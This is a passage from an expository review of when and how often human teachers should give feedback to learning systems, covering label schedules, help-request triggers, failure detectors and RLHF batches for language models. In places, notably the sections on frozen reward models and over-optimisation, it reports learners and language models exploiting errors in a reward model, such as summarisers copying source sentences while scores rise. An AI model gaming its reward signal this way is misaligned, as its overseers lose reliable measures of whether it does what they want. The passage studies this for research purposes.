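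Stopping labels late in a single run is a different and probably milder test than training a new learner on a frozen reward model, so this result does not prove that a teacher must not stop early. The new learner went through its own clumsy and half-skilled stages, while all the labels described what an earlier learner had done. It also had 50 million steps to find errors in a reward model that never changed. If a teacher instead stops labelling at step 45 million of one run, the learner has only five million steps left, its current behaviour is close to what the latest labels cover, and the teacher has already dealt with the loopholes the learner found earlier. The frozen models did have one advantage, because they came from the best run and had the complete set of labels.

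Under the full schedule, the teacher gives only about 250 labels, or 20 minutes of work, during the last five million steps. The results from the frozen models don't show whether a learner would start to exploit its reward model without those labels. A direct test would copy a learner and its reward model partway through a run, then continue the labels for one copy and stop them for the other.

### Three schedules with the same total

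In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues gave the PEBBLE method the same total number of labels under a constant, a decreasing and an increasing schedule, with ten runs each. The constant schedule is PEBBLE's default. Neither alternative brought a big gain in most of the tasks, and Lee and colleagues describe both as less effective than the constant schedule.

The schedules used the same total number of labels, so this is a better test of timing than the Atari experiments. In one way it should have favoured early labels, because the programmed teacher always picked the clip with the higher true score, even between two clumsy attempts that a person would find hard to tell apart. The decreasing schedule still did not perform better than the constant one.

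However, the decrease was mild. Lee and colleagues give the formula T/(t + T), where T is the length of one episode. They attribute it to earlier work that includes the 2017 experiments, but the constant there was far longer, at two million or five million frames. For a simulated walker with 1,000-step episodes and ten sessions, Lee and colleagues' formula would put about a third of the labels in the first session. The actual first session was only twice as large as under the constant schedule, so it contained a fifth of the labels. The result is therefore weak evidence about steeper schedules, or about ones that collect a quarter of the labels before training begins.

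PEBBLE may also be less sensitive to the timing of labels than other methods. The learner first practices without labels, which makes the first clips more varied. PEBBLE also rescores stored experience, so the learner can still benefit from its early attempts when better labels arrive later.

Even the constant schedule was front-loaded relative to a long run. With a budget of 1,000 labels, the walker finishes its ten feedback sessions by about step 200,000. If it trains for a million steps in total, it gets no new labels for the last four-fifths of training. In this line of research, a constant schedule usually means sessions of equal size until the budget runs out, rather than sessions spread over the whole run. Lee and colleagues therefore compared ways of distributing labels within the feedback period, but did not compare short feedback periods with long ones.

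### R4: frequent sessions first, then longer gaps

The newest direct evidence comes from R4, the rating method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. Its sessions stay the same size, usually ten ratings, but the gaps between them grow. The paper doesn't give the exact gaps, but suppose there are ten sessions, and the gaps before them are 4,000 steps, 8,000 steps and so on up to 40,000. The last session takes place at step 220,000, the same as with a constant gap of 22,000, but by step 60,000 the teacher has completed five sessions instead of two.

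A reward model starts as a neural network with random settings. According to R4's developers, frequent early feedback stops those settings from steering the learner for long, and longer gaps later give the learner time to adapt to each new version of the reward model. The learner then has new behaviour to show at the next session, so the ratings should be more informative. In the example, the learner practises for 40,000 steps before the last session, almost twice as long as under the constant schedule.

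They tested the schedule by removing it from R4, along with another feature, the method's way of choosing clips. R4 ranks the learner's 50 most recent attempts by predicted return, then takes a third of the clips from the top 30 per cent and the rest from the remaining attempts. In two of three simulated tasks, R4 did about as well without either feature. Either one alone was enough to maintain performance, and using both improved it slightly but consistently. So the schedule may help a little, but R4 didn't depend on it as long as it kept its way of choosing clips.

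The developers then tried the decreasing schedule on four rival methods that normally use a constant one: PEBBLE, its extension SURF, QPA (which collects feedback only on recent behaviour), and an older rating method. Their results stayed about the same or got worse, so the paper's main comparison uses the constant schedule for the rivals and the decreasing one for R4.

In that comparison, R4 often won by a wide margin. On a walking task, its average final return was 737, against 627 for QPA and 246 for PEBBLE. The schedule can explain little of this lead, since removing it had only a small effect when the developers tested this. R4 also uses a different kind of feedback and a different training objective. The methods received equal numbers of answers, but a preference label requires the teacher to watch two clips and a rating only one, so the teachers of PEBBLE, SURF and QPA had to judge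 twice as many clips.

A schedule might help R4 slightly but not its rivals because R4's finer classes for poor clips let it learn more from early sessions. For the first 40 ratings on the walking task, the programmed teacher used 16 classes, eight of them for returns below 100. After that it used ten, with only three below 100. The older rating method kept a fixed set of classes. Tuning could also explain the difference, since the rivals' developers chose their other settings with constant schedules in mind, and a new schedule might need new settings. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

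The schedule tests also used programmed ratings. The paper includes a study with eight people, who reported a low workload, but they rated a fixed set of clips, so the study did not test timing.

### Labels on current behaviour

The case for continuing to request labels rests largely on what Hu and colleagues call query-policy misalignment, the tendency to ask the teacher about behaviour that the learner no longer shows. They measured it on three simulated walking and running tasks by calculating how likely the current policy was to take the actions in each clip that PEBBLE sent to the teacher. The likelihood was low. When they took all the clips from recent attempts and changed nothing else, the likelihood rose and the learners did considerably better.

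They also derive a bound that shows why accuracy on current behaviour matters. Let ε be the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy produces, and α the average error in estimating Q-values from that reward model. The average error in the Q-values, compared with the true ones, is then at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the Q-values. The bound includes only errors on what the learner is doing now, so a designer with few labels has reason to use them there. But the bound applies only to the current policy. Once the policy changes, ε is an average over different behaviour, and the earlier labels may no longer keep it small.

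Labels on recent attempts are relevant when the teacher gives them, but they may not stay relevant. They may even lose relevance sooner, since they cover a narrower range of behaviour. This gives a designer who selects recent clips more reason to save some of the labelling budget for later. In the toy model of stale labels, a large first batch followed by a smaller, steady number did better than either extreme when labels lost their relevance quickly. Christiano and Ibarz's schedules also started with a large batch, but their label rates kept falling.

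The number of recent attempts to choose from also matters. Hu and colleagues usually kept the latest ten. On a four-legged running task, keeping 50 removed the benefit because many came from outdated policies. Keeping very few can also hurt, since clips from nearly identical attempts give the teacher little to compare.

Their complete method, QPA, also draws half of the learner's practice data from recent experience and turns each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips. On a walking task, QPA reached an average return of 672 with 60 labels, while PEBBLE reached 571 with 150. Better use of labels can thus save more of a teacher's time than any schedule change described above.

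Other researchers have had mixed results with QPA. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, tested it on six tasks in which a robot arm handles doors, locks and windows. QPA and PEBBLE both finished with an average success rate of 53 per cent. QPA was better at pressing a handle (80 per cent against 42) and worse at closing a window (26 against 60). In the R4 experiments, QPA beat PEBBLE on a two-legged walker but had lower average returns on both tasks with a four-legged robot. Recent clips are therefore not always the most useful. Ni and colleagues choose pairs of clips in which the robot clearly moves, and in different directions, so that the teacher can easily tell them apart. Their best version combined this with a bonus for exploring states that resemble the teacher's preferred clips, and raised the average success rate to 97 per cent.

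### Training after the last session

Hu and colleagues saw signs that learners do worse after the labels end. On two tasks with a four-legged robot, QPA at first learned faster than a learner that received the true reward, but its progress stalled after the labels ran out. In a further experiment, the teacher gave more labels and continued throughout training. QPA then often learned faster than the learner with the true reward, and on the running task it also reached a higher score. This suggests that late labels are useful, but some of the gain may have come from the greater number of labels and not from their timing.

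The results of Ni and colleagues are more encouraging for a designer who wants to stop requesting labels early, although they did not set out to test this approach. Their software requested between 5 and 20 labels every 5,000 steps until it had used a budget of 250 or 1,000. These settings imply that the last session took place between about step 125,000 and step 510,000, depending on the task. They report success rates at step 500,000 and step one million, so their results cover roughly half a million steps with almost no new labels.

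Most learners continued to improve. Across seven methods and six tasks, the success rate rose in 27 of the 42 cases, stayed the same in eight and fell in seven. PEBBLE's average rose from 48 to 53 per cent, QPA's from 45 to 53, and that of the best version of SENIOR from 88 to 97. The largest fall was ten percentage points, for RUNE on the window-opening task. None of these averages collapsed the way performance did in Montezuma's Revenge.

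Still, no learner in this experiment continued to receive labels, so we can't tell how much more the others would have improved with them. The tasks were also short and had a clear end, such as an open door. A reward model for a long game probably has more errors for a learner to exploit. The software here could measure success, which made a falling success rate easy to notice. People who use labels because they have no such measure may need some late labels just to find out whether the learner is still doing what they want.

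### The schedule comparisons side by side

Programmed teachers gave the labels in all the comparisons below, except in some of Ibarz and colleagues' runs with the two largest label budgets.

| Study | Schedules compared | Equal totals? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robotics | Decreasing; all labels at the start | Yes, 700 each | All at the start did poorly |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Decreasing; all labels at the start | Nearly: 5,500 and 5,000 | All at the start did poorly; some Pong players never scored |
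| Ibarz and colleagues, label budgets | Four decreasing schedules of the same shape | No: 1,133 to 6,800 | Effect of more labels varied by game; timing not tested |
| Ibarz and colleagues, frozen models | Labels during training; new learner with no labels of its own | No | New learner much worse in three games, significantly better in none |
| Lee and colleagues | Constant; decreasing; increasing | Yes | No big gain over constant in most tasks |
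| *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, R4 | With and without the decreasing schedule and special choice of clips | Yes | Similar in two of three tasks without both; small gains from combining them |
| *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, rival methods | Constant; decreasing | Yes | Decreasing was similar or worse |
| Hu and colleagues | Labels that end early; labels throughout training | No, more labels in the longer schedule | Progress stalled after an early end; fast learning with labels throughout |

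## Asking when help is needed instead of by the clock

A designer who fixes a schedule in advance has to guess when the learner will struggle. If the learner stalls after the last session, as Hu and colleagues' learners did, it gets no more help. The alternative is a trigger, a rule that requests help when some measurement of the learner crosses a limit. Requests may then become rarer as the learner improves, without anyone scheduling the decline. The distance check in Plaut and colleagues' proofs is a trigger, as is the rule that had some Pac-Man learners call their teacher in important states. Other triggers respond to stalled progress, the risk of failure or the value of the next answer.

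### Asking when progress stops

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose a trigger called SPARQ. The learner tracks its progress, ΔJ, which is the change in its average return or in its distance from the goal. At each step, it asks the teacher for an action if three conditions hold:

- **Progress test:** performance has fallen by more than a threshold ε, or has not improved for P steps (the patience).
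- **Cooldown:** at least C steps have passed since the last request.
- **Budget:** some requests are left.

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest a patience of one to two typical episodes. They adjust the cooldown until the average request rate matches the feedback budget, so the designer still largely sets the number of requests, while their timing depends on the trigger.

In the following made-up run, the software checks once per round of training. It uses a threshold of 5 percentage points, a patience of two rounds, a cooldown of one round and a budget of four requests.

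| Round | Success rate | What happens | Requests left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Nothing to compare yet | 4 |
| 2 | 10% | No request: only one round without improvement | 4 |
| 3 | 10% | Request: two rounds without improvement | 3 |
| 4–6 | 25%, 45%, 60% | No request: steady progress | 3 |
| 7 | 48% | Request: a fall of 12 points | 2 |
| 8–10 | 66%, 80%, 95% | No request: steady progress | 2 |
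| 11 | 95% | No request: only one round without improvement | 2 |
| 12 | 95% | Request: two rounds without improvement | 1 |
| 13 | 95% | No request: cooldown | 1 |
| 14 | 95% | Request: still no improvement | 0 |
| 15 | 70% | No request: budget empty | 0 |

The learner makes its first two requests when it needs help. It makes the other two when it has nothing left to learn, because the progress test gives the same result for a learner that is stuck and one that has finished. That leaves no requests for round 15, when performance drops. Half of the requests come in the last four rounds, so they don't decrease over the run. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H also saw occasional requests after their learner had mastered its task. They suggest blocking requests while the success rate stays above a set level, which would have saved two requests for round 15.

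SPARQ was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube from a random spot on a table, with a programmed teacher. After 50,000 steps, learners without help succeeded 61 per cent of the time, while learners that asked at every step, at random or by the SPARQ rule all reached 100 per cent. Asking at every step took 1.33 requests per success. SPARQ took about half as many, 0.66, but random requests took slightly fewer still, 0.63. SPARQ's request rate stayed low and steady throughout training.

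Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute the tie to the simplicity of the task, in which many moments are about equally good for a request. The results support this explanation, because a learner that asks at every step makes only 1.33 requests per success, so its attempts last just a step or two and timing can hardly matter. The budget did not affect the result either, since even this learner used only 26.6 per cent of it.

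The experiment therefore shows that full feedback was wasteful, but not that SPARQ chose good moments to ask for it. Random requests at the same rate are an easy control to run, and a more sophisticated trigger justifies its extra settings only if it beats them. It is more likely to do so where a few moments matter far more than the rest. In Amir and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments, for example, learners that called the teacher at random did worse.

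Progress is still a natural thing to watch when deciding whether to ask for help. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyses real takeovers and models people's decisions to step in as a response to the robot's recent progress.

### Novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger, the 2021 method of Hoque and colleagues, hands control to the teacher if the robot's situation tests as too novel or too risky. To measure novelty, the software trains several copies of the policy on different samples of the teacher's data and checks how much their actions differ. Risk is 1 minus the estimated probability, discounted for delay, that the robot will finish the task. The risk test matters because familiar places can be difficult. A robot that threads a ring over a cylinder has been at the cylinder many times, but the ring still gets stuck there. With both tests, the trained robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help. With either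 test removed, it succeeded in 49.

Both thresholds follow from the user's target rate for calls, α. The risk threshold is

$$\beta = \text{the } (1-\alpha)\text{-quantile of } \text{Risk}(s) \text{ over all states } s \text{ the robot has visited}$$

and the software sets the novelty threshold in the same way. If the robot has visited 5,000 states and α is 1 per cent, the 50 riskiest states lie above the threshold. With this target, novelty triggered calls on 1.15 per cent of steps and risk on 0.79 per cent. Each figure is close to the target, but together they are nearly twice as high.

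Because the threshold is a quantile, it changes as the robot's risk levels change. The riskiest 1 per cent of states might have a risk above 0.6 early in training and above 0.1 later. About the same share of states still triggers a call, so the rule directs help to the worst moments without reducing the amount of help very much. The user has to lower α to make requests less frequent over time. Hoque and colleagues suggest that α could vary, for instance by falling at night when fewer operators are available, but that would follow the teacher's needs rather than the learner's.

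*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces AIM, a method meant to reduce requests without such adjustments. AIM trains a network to predict whether the teacher would step in. The training target is −1 for the teacher's own actions and +1 for learner actions that clearly differ from the teacher's. As the learner comes to agree with the teacher, the predictions fall and the learner asks for help less often.

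In a driving simulator, AIM's learner completed 82 per cent of its test drives after 2,000 steps of supervision from the teacher, against 58 per cent for ThriftyDAgger's. AIM's learner requested help less often as it mastered each hazard, while ThriftyDAgger's kept requesting it at the same obstacles. AIM also sets its threshold as a quantile, at the top 5 per cent of predictions, so its designers still influence how often it requests help. The teacher was a trained program that completed 84 per cent of drives, and AIM was not compared with random requests.

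### Stopping when an answer costs more than it is worth

A trigger can also weigh the next answer against its cost. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, do this for preference labels. The robot holds beliefs about the user's preferences ω, such as how much speed matters compared with distance from obstacles. The worth of a question Q is its information gain I, the amount by which the answer q should reduce the robot's uncertainty about ω, measured in bits. Before each question, the software computes

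$$r^* = \max_Q \; \big[\, I(\omega; q \mid Q) - c(Q) \,\big]$$

where c(Q) is the cost of the question. If r* is negative, the robot stops asking.

Suppose a user is equally likely to be hurried or cautious. A hurried user picks the faster of two clips 90 per cent of the time, and a cautious user picks the slower one 90 per cent of the time. The robot asks a question only if the answer is expected to provide more than 0.1 bits of information about which type the user is. The first answer provides 0.53 bits on average. If the user picks the faster clip, the probability that the user is hurried rises to 90 per cent, and a second question of the same kind is expected to provide 0.21 bits. If the second answer matches the first, a third is expected to provide only 0.03 bits, so the robot stops. If the second answer contradicts the first, the two types are equally likely again, so the next question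 is expected to provide 0.53 bits and the robot asks it.

The same formula favours questions that people can answer. A choice between clips of the robot moving at 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would split its hypotheses neatly, but users can hardly tell the clips apart, so their answers would carry little information.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is the best time to stop. Later answers partly repeat earlier ones, so no question in a longer series can be expected to add more than the best single question would add now. If that question isn't worth asking, the series isn't either.

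This need not contradict the finding of Krueger and colleagues that a learner which values answers one at a time stops too early, because their finding concerns reward, which may not have diminishing returns as information does. The stopping rule maximises information minus cost, which is not the same as maximising the robot's eventual performance.

The proof also requires that no better question becomes available later. Bıyık and colleagues drew 500,000 pairs of clips in advance and chose all questions from that pool. A robot that is still training keeps producing new behaviour, which could supply better questions, so its software would have to repeat the calculation even after the robot had stopped asking.

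The designer must also assign the teacher's time a value in bits, so that it can be compared with the information a question would provide. Bıyık and colleagues set this value by finding where learning levelled off for 100 simulated users, then tried the stopping rule on 100 others. In all four simulated tasks, the total information gained minus the value of the teacher's time was close to the best achievable when the rule stopped. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same result for its version of the rule. The human participants in the 2019 work answered a fixed 15 questions per method, so the rule was not tested with people there.

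### Learning when help works

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) trains a tunnel-exploring robot to predict both how far it will get alone and how much an intervention would add, since a call is no use if the operator can't get the robot moving. The robot learns when to call using recordings of 134 simulated missions. In the training reward, a call that leads to progress earns more than 6 points and a useless intervention loses 1. An unanswered call earns 1 point if the robot stays stuck and loses 1 if it gets going by itself.

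In simulations and a study with a physical robot, a learned rule for calling for help made fewer unnecessary calls than a simple trigger, which called when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored no new area for 10 seconds. The learned rule also helped novices without making experts perform worse. The robot's navigation did not improve with training, so the work shows how to time calls but not how they should change as a learner improves.

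*UniIntervene*, from June 2026, applies a learned trigger to robots during reinforcement learning. It estimates the value V of the robot's current course, on a scale on which 1 means that the task is complete. It then adds up how far recent progress fell short of an expected gain ε per step:

$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\epsilon - \Delta V_{t-i}\big]$$

ΔV is the change in value over one step, K is the number of recent steps in the sum, and γ_r is a factor below 1 that gives older steps less weight. If ε is 0.02, γ_r is 0.9 and the value has not changed for three steps, the sum is 0.054. R is then 0.038 if the robot is stuck at a value of 0.3, but only 0.005 if it is stuck at 0.9, so the system allows a longer stall before asking for help near the end of a task.

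When R is high, the software first searches a memory of earlier interventions for a promising state that the robot reached after similar trouble, and steers the robot there. The operator steps in only if the robot still needs help.

On five real tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a computer memory module, UniIntervene was compared with HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator corrects the robot throughout training. The share of steps under human control was 14.6 per cent with UniIntervene and 34.3 per cent with HIL-SERL, a reduction of 57 per cent. Average success was seven percentage points higher with UniIntervene, at 88 per cent compared with 81 per cent. The paper's figure of 8.6 per cent is the relative gain. Each average comes from only 100 test attempts, so the gain could be due to chance.

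Much of the saving comes from software doing the operator's work rather than from better timing. A further test on two of the tasks is more informative about the trigger. A version that reacted to momentary drops in value instead of the trend needed human control for 16.9 per cent of steps and had a success rate of 85 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent and 95 per cent for the full system.

UniIntervene learns its value estimates before the robot starts training, so they can become outdated as the robot improves. Its October 2026 successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns during training which of three controllers should act. One is the learner's own policy, another steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and the third is a program of prepared movements. The system loses reward for using either kind of help. It also periodically makes the learner act alone, and lengthens these tests after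 the learner passes several in a row.

| System | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL (automated recovery from one demonstration) | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

This comparison shared three of its five tasks with the earlier one. UniIntervene did not succeed more often than HIL-SERL here, but it still needed far less human control. The longest UniIntervene++ run, in which the robot learned to transfer a ring, took 131 minutes. At the reported rates, a person would steer the robot for about 24 seconds of a run of that length with UniIntervene++ and for 51 minutes with HIL-SERL.

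But the robot still received some form of assistance in 56 per cent of steps under UniIntervene++, slightly more than the human share under HIL-SERL, and software provided nearly all of it. The software's help depends on work done before training starts. When the team removed the program of prepared movements, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested.

In the ring task, the learner's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate rose from zero to 88 per cent. Assistance therefore fell steeply without a preset schedule. Humans took over mostly early in training, when the policy was most likely to act unsafely.

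The team also tried choosing among the three controllers at random, with fixed probabilities. The success rate was 75 per cent on the ring task and 80 per cent on towel folding, compared with 88 and 85 per cent when the choices were learned. This is better evidence than the cube-picking experiment that the timing of help matters. However, the random version picked the learner's own policy only 30 per cent of the time outside the probes, so the two versions probably also differed in how much help they gave.

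### Learners that are confidently wrong

A trigger misses errors that don't affect the signal it measures. In one drive that Cai and colleagues describe, the car in front suddenly turned right and the learner needed help, but the policies in its ensemble agreed, so an uncertainty trigger did not request any. The same trigger requested help on a later curve that the learner could handle. Progress tests have a similar weakness when the learner's only measure of progress is a reward model. With Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models, for example, the predicted reward kept rising, so SPARQ would have had no reason to request feedback.

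*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) measures how often failure detectors miss failures, though with robots that had finished training. It compares nine detectors in eight simulated settings and on one real two-armed robot, with each detector tuned to raise false alarms in about 10 per cent of successful attempts. On average, the detectors caught between 45 and 69 per cent of failures, but in single settings the figure ranged from 6 to 94 per cent. In one missed failure, a robot told to turn off a stove burner turned on a different one. It had misinterpreted the instruction, and its movements showed no sign of uncertainty.

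False alarms also limit how far the number of requests can fall as the learner improves. Suppose a detector catches 69 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of successful attempts. If the learner fails in 50 of its first 100 attempts, the teacher gets about 40 requests. When it fails in 10 of 100, the teacher gets about 16 requests, nine of them false alarms, and the detector misses about three failures. When it fails in one of 100, the teacher still gets about 11 requests, almost all of them false alarms.

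A designer can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed failures, or the reverse. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's actions are also uncertain. This reduces false alarms, and in that paper's tests the detector still caught 91 per cent of failures. In the nine-detector comparison, with other tasks and limited data for tuning, it caught 57 per cent. A detector that raises an alarm on either sign, as in ThriftyDAgger, misses fewer failures but interrupts more often.

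Newer monitors can do much better in favourable conditions. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 99 per cent of failures in one test, with false alarms in 3 per cent of successful attempts, although half of its alarms came ten or more steps after the failure began. On a physical robot, false alarms rose to 13 per cent. There, the monitor had at most 14 failures per task to learn from, and because the operator stopped failing attempts early, only 9 to 14 per cent of the frames in those attempts showed the failure itself. A teacher who steps in early may therefore leave a monitor with little to learn from.

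One remedy is to correct the confidence scores. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) studies robots that use a vision-language model to pick the best of several planned actions. The model can be overconfident and choose a faulty action when it should reject them all. Yuan and colleagues first run the model on tasks with known answers and record the probability it gives to the correct answers.

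Suppose the correct option gets a probability of at least 0.15 in 95 per cent of those tasks. The robot then keeps every option that gets at least 0.15 in new tasks. If the model gives 0.80 to the left hole and 0.17 to the right hole, the robot keeps both and asks the user which one they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over. This improved results by 30 per cent in ambiguous situations, compared with methods that used the model's confidence without correcting it. But the guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the test tasks. A learner's behaviour changes during training, so designers would have to repeat the correction, which requires more human labels.

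Another remedy is to check some attempts regardless of the learner's confidence, like the random requests in Plaut and colleagues' proofs. This can be slow. If a learner makes a confident mistake in one attempt in 20 and the teacher checks one in 20 at random, the teacher will see the mistake about once in 400 attempts. The probes in UniIntervene++ test the learner far more often without using the teacher's time, but they need a demonstrated path to compare the learner with.

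### What the teacher can plan for

With a fixed schedule, the teacher knows the dates and the workload beforehand. A trigger makes at least one of them uncertain.

| Rule | What the designer sets | What the teacher knows beforehand | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Number and dates of requests | Both | No help with problems after the last session |
| SPARQ | Budget, patience, threshold, cooldown | The maximum number of requests | Requests for a learner that has finished |
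| ThriftyDAgger | Target rate | The approximate rate | Requests continue after the learner has improved |
| Stopping rule | Cost of a question | When questions start, but not how many will follow | Questions end before new behaviour appears |
| UniIntervene++ | Penalties for help, rules for probes | Little, though takeovers are likely to come early | No suitable automated help for a new kind of failure |

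Triggers also differ in how often they interrupt the teacher. In Hoque and colleagues' study with the card-matching game, SafeDAgger interrupted people 22.1 times on average, and ThriftyDAgger interrupted them 7.9 times. With ThriftyDAgger, people found more pairs of cards (33.0 instead of 17.7), and the robots completed more tasks (9.2 instead of 3.0). The choice of trigger can therefore save a teacher a lot of time, but the study did not compare either trigger with a fixed schedule.

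Teachers may also want to know why the robot is asking for help. An operator can understand a rule like "less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds" and predict when it will apply, which is much harder with a trained network. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) counts nine systems that learn when or how to intervene and six that use rules or thresholds. It describes rules as easy to inspect but brittle when conditions change, and finds that almost none of the work addresses how to assure the behaviour of the systems that learn.

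For preference labels, a team can combine a trigger with fixed appointments. The software can save clips whenever progress stalls or the reward models disagree, and the teacher can judge them all on Friday afternoon. If few clips have accumulated, the session is short. Takeovers can't wait for an appointment, because a robot with a slipping cup needs help within seconds.

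## Language models: one round of human labels or many

Developers of language models can collect preference labels in batches because they can store a chatbot's replies until someone has time to compare them. They have to decide how many batches to collect and how large to make each one.

In the one-round design, teachers label only the initial model's replies, and the language model then trains against the resulting reward model without further human input. In the iterated design, teachers label the newest model's replies after each period of training, and the developers retrain the reward model.

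### Learners that can already write

The one-round design collects all the human feedback at the start, a schedule that worked badly for the Atari-playing agents of Christiano and colleagues. It suits language models better because they learn to write from huge amounts of text before anyone labels their replies, and many also train on examples of good answers. Even the earliest labels therefore compare fluent replies. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting from its initial behaviour, which keeps it close to the kind of text the labels cover.

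One round of labels can be enough for a simple task. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 model to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. For each label, a teacher picked the best of four continuations. Models trained on 5,000 labels of the initial model's text did about as well as models whose 5,000 labels arrived throughout training. In comparisons between the two, the models trained on the initial labels won 50 per cent of the time for the cheerful style and 48 per cent for the descriptive style.

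### From continuous labelling to batches

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues saw a difference. They used a decreasing schedule. Before practice episode n out of N, the teachers had to have given at least

$$l(n) = L_0 + (L - L_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{n}{N}\right)^2\right]$$

labels, where L₀ is the size of the first batch and L the total. This makes the label rate fall in a straight line to zero. Of the labels after the first batch, 19 per cent come in the first tenth of the run and 1 per cent in the last tenth. The team also collected labels at a constant rate to check whether the current model beat the original.

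With 60,000 labels each, the model with continuing labels beat the one-round model on 64 per cent of Reddit posts and 65 per cent of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71 per cent for Reddit. But in the same tests, a model with 30,000 continuing labels beat one with 60,000 on 60 per cent of the Reddit posts. The extra labels are unlikely to have made the model worse, so chance differences between training runs may be almost as large as the apparent benefit of continuing.

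Continuous labelling also caused practical problems. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and by the time the team noticed poor labels, the reward model had often already learned from them. The summarisers ended up copying whole sentences from the source, 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. The teachers preferred copied sentences, which are usually accurate and easy to check, so fresh labels could not correct the copying.

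OpenAI then began sending teachers comparisons in large batches. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) retrained the reward model after each batch on all the labels collected so far. They chose which models' summaries to include as they went, without a systematic plan. Fewer than a quarter of the comparisons used to train the last reward model included a summary from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

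For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected three sets of comparisons. The first came from an initial model. The second came from a model that wrote several replies, usually 16, and showed the one its reward model scored highest. The third came from models that the team retrained about once a week for five weeks. Because reinforcement learning tends to make replies less varied, they gave teachers several versions of the model at once. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

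| Project | Labels over time | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Up to 60,000 in one run | Rate falls to zero |
| Stiennon and colleagues | About 11,000, then 31,000, 5,000 and 18,000 more | Irregular |
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness | 44,000, then 52,000 and 22,000 | Smallest set last |
| *Llama 2* | 14 weekly batches | Later batches generally larger |

These shapes are weak evidence of which schedule is best, because practical matters influenced them. Llama 2's batches grew as Meta took on more teachers and the existing ones became faster.

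### Later comparisons are harder

The three projects that used batches all found that good replies are hard to tell apart. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, two researchers agreed about 80 per cent of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human one, but only about 65 per cent when both summaries came from the same model trained by reinforcement learning. The final reward model of Bai and colleagues predicted the teachers' choices with 74 per cent accuracy on the first set of comparisons, 70 per cent on the second and 67 per cent on the third. In *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that teachers rated as almost equal rose sharply over the project.

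The information measure used for robot questions gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost when agreement falls. An answer that matches another expert's judgement 80 per cent of the time carries about 0.28 bits of information about that judgement. At 65 per cent, it carries about 0.07 bits, a quarter as much. For language models, the first labels are therefore probably the most informative individually, although later labels concern replies that the model writes now. Robots show the opposite pattern, since their clumsy early clips are often the hardest to judge.

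Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels helped the reward model less than confident ones, but that leaving them out made the model worse. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons with the weakest preferences. Under that rule, a later batch would need more comparisons to produce the same number of usable labels.

### How a fixed reward model fails

The main argument for collecting more labels later in training is over-optimisation, in which a model's score on the reward model keeps rising while the quality of its replies falls. Stiennon and colleagues found that light training against a reward model improved summaries, as judged by humans, but heavy training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

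Measuring this effect precisely takes more labels than human teachers can provide. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human teacher with a reward model of six billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained language models against the smaller reward models and tracked how the large model's scores changed.

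They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the old one to write the new model's replies. For example, writing 1,000 replies and keeping the highest-scoring one gives a KL divergence of about 5.9. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

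$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly errors in the reward model reduce it. If α is 1 and β is 0.3, the true score is 2.6 at a distance of 5, peaks at 3.1 at a distance of about 10, falls to 2.0 at 20 and reaches zero at 28.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the language model producing replies unlike those in the labelled data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length. The language model then writes ever longer answers, well past the point where extra length helps.

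A stronger penalty for drifting did not solve the problem in their experiments. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to results from methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4 judging quality.

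### What extra rounds add
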